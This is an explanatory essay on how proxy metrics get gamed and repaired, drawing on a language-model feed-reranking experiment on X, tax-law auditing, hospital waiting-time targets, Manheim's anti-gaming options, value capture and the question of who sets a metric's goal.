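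The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds without X's cooperation. After three days without changes, the extension moved polarising posts far down the feed for a week in one experiment and added more of them in a separate experiment. Each experiment had a control group whose feeds stayed the same. Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

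| | Fewer polarising posts | More polarising posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure compared with controls | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Effect on warmth after the experiment | +2.11 (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Effect on warmth while using the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |

These effects are small on a 100-point scale, but Piccardi and colleagues calculate that each equals about three years of change in hostility between US parties. The effects did not differ detectably between Democrats and Republicans. Participants who saw fewer polarising posts also felt less angry and less sad while using the feed, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey.

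The experiment found no statistically significant differences in engagement under the new ranking. The researchers expect any real effect to be small, but the experiment was too small to confirm this. Participants who saw fewer polarising posts reshared 0.46% of posts, compared with 0.74% in the control group. If that gap were real, a platform that adopted the ranking would lose more than a third of its reshares.

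The new score measures which attitudes a post expresses, but not whether the post is true or important. An accurate report on politicians who support violence might quote enough of their statements to reach the threshold of four. Warmth towards the other party is also only a proxy for a healthy democracy. People might feel warmer because they know less about what that party's leaders are doing.

Most importantly, nobody was trying to beat the score. The people who wrote the posts didn't know about the experiment, and it lasted only a week. If X adopted the score, campaigners would learn which phrasings it misses, and the most successful ones would spread. The experiment shows that a language model can supply a usable alternative to engagement, but not that the alternative would keep working once people tried to beat it.

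### Why laws and targets are harder to repair than software

Unlike a programming task, a tax code has no reference solution, and legislators have no agreed set of fair tax returns to test each change against. Fratrič and colleagues had to label plans in their simulation as tax avoidance if profits exceeded a threshold, which could also catch a company that was simply well organised. The rule they learned from these labels had a precision of 83%, so about one in six of the plans it would have banned had not been labelled as avoidance. They warn that a ban can do more harm than good if it blocks too much legitimate behaviour, and advise targeting only the most severe cases.

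A finance ministry could rerun last year's tax returns under a new rule, but those returns record how people behaved under the old one. A code grader avoids this problem because old programs stay the same when the tests change. Platforms are better placed than governments because they can try a new ranking on randomly chosen users and compare them with everyone else. However, such a trial misses how people who write posts would respond, because they react only once enough of their audience sees the new ranking.

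In the 2000s, the government set targets for waiting times in English emergency departments. According to Thomas and Uminsky, some hospitals adapted by cancelling scheduled operations to move staff to the emergency department, keeping patients waiting in ambulances, or putting stretchers in hallways and counting them as beds. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% said so in a survey. The survey gave auditors a separate record of waiting times, but it couldn't show the harm to people whose operations were cancelled.

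An AI auditor might have predicted some of these tricks from the wording of the target. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2018) calls this pre-gaming, where designers, before adopting a measure, imagine how people could cheat it. He warns against responding with a rule for every trick. If a school measures teachers by classroom hours, they may neglect preparation, but if it also prescribes preparation hours, it takes away their freedom to decide what their pupils need.

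### Repairs that don't need a perfect proxy

Manheim's other suggestions change how an organisation uses its measures, so they can help even when every available measure is faulty, though each has a drawback.

| Option | How it limits gaming | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the measure secret | People can't aim at what they don't know | Secrecy erodes with repeated use and looks unfair |
| Choose measures or weights at random | Gaming any one measure pays less | Rewards may seem arbitrary |
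| Use several measures | A trick that raises one may lower another | People find it harder to see what to aim for, and designers to see how they will cheat |
| Settle part of the measure afterwards | The organisation can discard measures that people gamed | Feedback comes late, and officials may abuse their discretion |
| Include human judgement | Colleagues can notice work that no number captures | It takes time and rewards flattery |
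| Reward reaching a threshold | Nobody gains by pushing the measure further | People may stop at the threshold, or treat a limit as a target |
| Don't measure | There is nothing to game | Problems may go unnoticed |

Choosing a performance measure at random can remove the incentive to fake results. Suppose a hospital manager can earn a $10,000 bonus for a good result on a measure, and faking that result takes $3,000 worth of effort. If the manager knows the measure in advance, faking it gains $7,000. If the health ministry instead announces five measures and draws one at random at the end of the year, faking a single measure brings in $2,000 on average and still costs $3,000, an average loss of $1,000. A manager who really improves the hospital does well on all five and still gets the full bonus. Randomisation doesn't make any of the measures more accurate, and it fails if one trick raises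 all five or if faking each one costs less than $2,000.

The acceptable options depend on whom they affect. A law firm can judge its lawyers on several criteria, as Clifford Chance did when it replaced billable hours with seven criteria, including quality of work and mentoring. A platform can keep the details of its ranking secret and change them often. A government can't fairly tax people under a secret or random formula, and Manheim notes that public bodies face a higher standard of fairness. Tax authorities sometimes use judgement after the fact, as the IRS did with early payments of property tax, but this leaves honest taxpayers less certain of what they owe.

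Thresholds need similar care. A salesperson who gets a fixed bonus for reaching a target has less reason to pester customers than one who earns more for every sale. But when regulators limited airline crews' working hours, airlines began scheduling crews as close to the limit as they could, and Manheim thinks some crews may be more overworked than before.

### Do better metrics miss the harm?

Some philosophers think that a better metric may not address the real problem. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* discusses Nguyen's account of "value capture", in which a simplified metric replaces a complex value and distorts what people care about. On this view, a teacher who has come to care about test scores instead of learning has lost something that an improved test wouldn't restore. A better test could make matters worse, because the teacher could more easily believe that the score is all that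 matters.

Neth agrees that something goes wrong in such cases but thinks we can't tell from distortion alone whether a metric is bad overall. All proxies leave something out, and people still need them when the true value is too complicated to measure. He therefore asks when maximising a proxy leads to worse outcomes. In his example, people care equally about happiness x and beauty y, so the true value is x + y, and limited resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best outcome is about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Maximising happiness alone produces about 4.25 of it and no beauty. This is a loss for a society that started with 3 of each, a total of 6, but a small gain for one that started with 2 of each, a total of 4.

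Nguyen's supporters could reply that this example assumes away their concern by keeping the true value fixed at x + y. Under value capture, people stop caring about beauty at all, so nobody would notice the loss or want to repair the metric.

Defenders of metrics can reply that value capture is less of a concern when the people affected never see the score. The patients in the health-cost audit did not adopt predicted spending as a personal goal. Getting extra care mattered to them, and a better target identified more of those who needed it. Value capture is a stronger objection to metrics that people use to judge themselves or their colleagues, such as test scores, step counts and citations. Manheim, who partly agrees with the sceptics on this point, cites research on civil servants which found that autonomy works better than close measurement, and he recommends abandoning some metrics altogether.

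Another answer is to describe values more fully before measuring anything. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes aligning AI systems and institutions together, using "thick models of value". Engagement is a measure that shows why a richer description is useful. Thomas and Uminsky quote the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who compares recommendation systems to a school cafeteria that keeps serving crisps and sweets because children eat them. An auditor who had only the record of meals would conclude that the cafeteria was doing well, because the record shows what the children crave but not what they would choose if better food were on offer, or what they would want for their own children.

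Even a richer description has to be turned back into a number before a computer can rank anything. Piccardi and colleagues, for example, reduced eight carefully described attitudes to a cut-off of four. The written description is still useful because it gives people grounds to challenge the number. In *Measuring the right thing*, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025) recommend choosing and defending a specific interpretation of a value such as fairness before choosing a metric for it.

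Bank lending shows how a fairness measure can work against its purpose. A bank could aim to approve the same share of applicants from each group, or to make certain kinds of error equally often for each group, but in almost all cases it can't satisfy every such measure at once. In simulations by Liu and other researchers, equal approval rates sometimes harmed the disadvantaged group, because more of its members received loans they couldn't repay. Someone who had written down that the purpose was to improve people's finances could see from this that equal approval rates were the wrong measure, even though the policy would have looked successful from the approval rates alone.

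### Who may set the goal

Writing down the purpose is harder when people disagree about it. Manheim points out that a committee whose members want incompatible things may have no coherent goal for a metric to capture. Suppose three legislators disagree about what matters most in a tax law:

| | First priority | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislator A | Revenue | Simplicity | Protecting the poor |
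| Legislator B | Simplicity | Protecting the poor | Revenue |
| Legislator C | Protecting the poor | Revenue | Simplicity |

Two of the three put revenue above simplicity, two put simplicity above protecting the poor, and two put protecting the poor above revenue. An auditor who tried to infer the legislature's goal from majority votes would find that each goal loses to another. A better model wouldn't help, because there is no consistent majority ranking to find. Manheim recommends structured discussion aimed at a compromise that everyone can accept, even if nobody thinks it is the best outcome.

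Some loopholes are deliberate. Schneier describes how lobbyists got special tax breaks into the 2017 law, including one for oil and gas partnerships. An audit might flag such a provision as a fault, but the legislators who voted for it may have wanted that result. Whether it counts as a misspecified proxy depends on whether it is judged against the goals of those legislators, of most voters or of everyone who pays for the tax break. Fratrič and colleagues deliberately leave changes to the law to human policy-makers.

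The same question arises for social media. In the experiment on X, the researchers chose the eight attitudes, drawing on work about threats that concern both political parties. Neither the users nor the people whose posts moved down had a say. Thomas and Uminsky recommend involving the people a metric will affect most, and combining metrics with those people's own accounts. An AI auditor could help by showing each group what a proposed score would raise or lower, but it can't decide whose objections should count.

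People can object only if they know what an audit found. Fratrič and colleagues want anyone to be able to test new laws, and they want the results stored in a public database. Blair-Stanek and colleagues published only 5 of their 36 tax strategies, partly because the rest could help people avoid tax, but they gave all 36 to IRS researchers. Publication is safest while a law is still a draft, because nobody can use its loopholes yet and legislators can still close them. A tax authority has good reason to keep a loophole in an existing law secret until it is ready to act, but in the meantime voters can't tell whether it is doing anything about the loophole.
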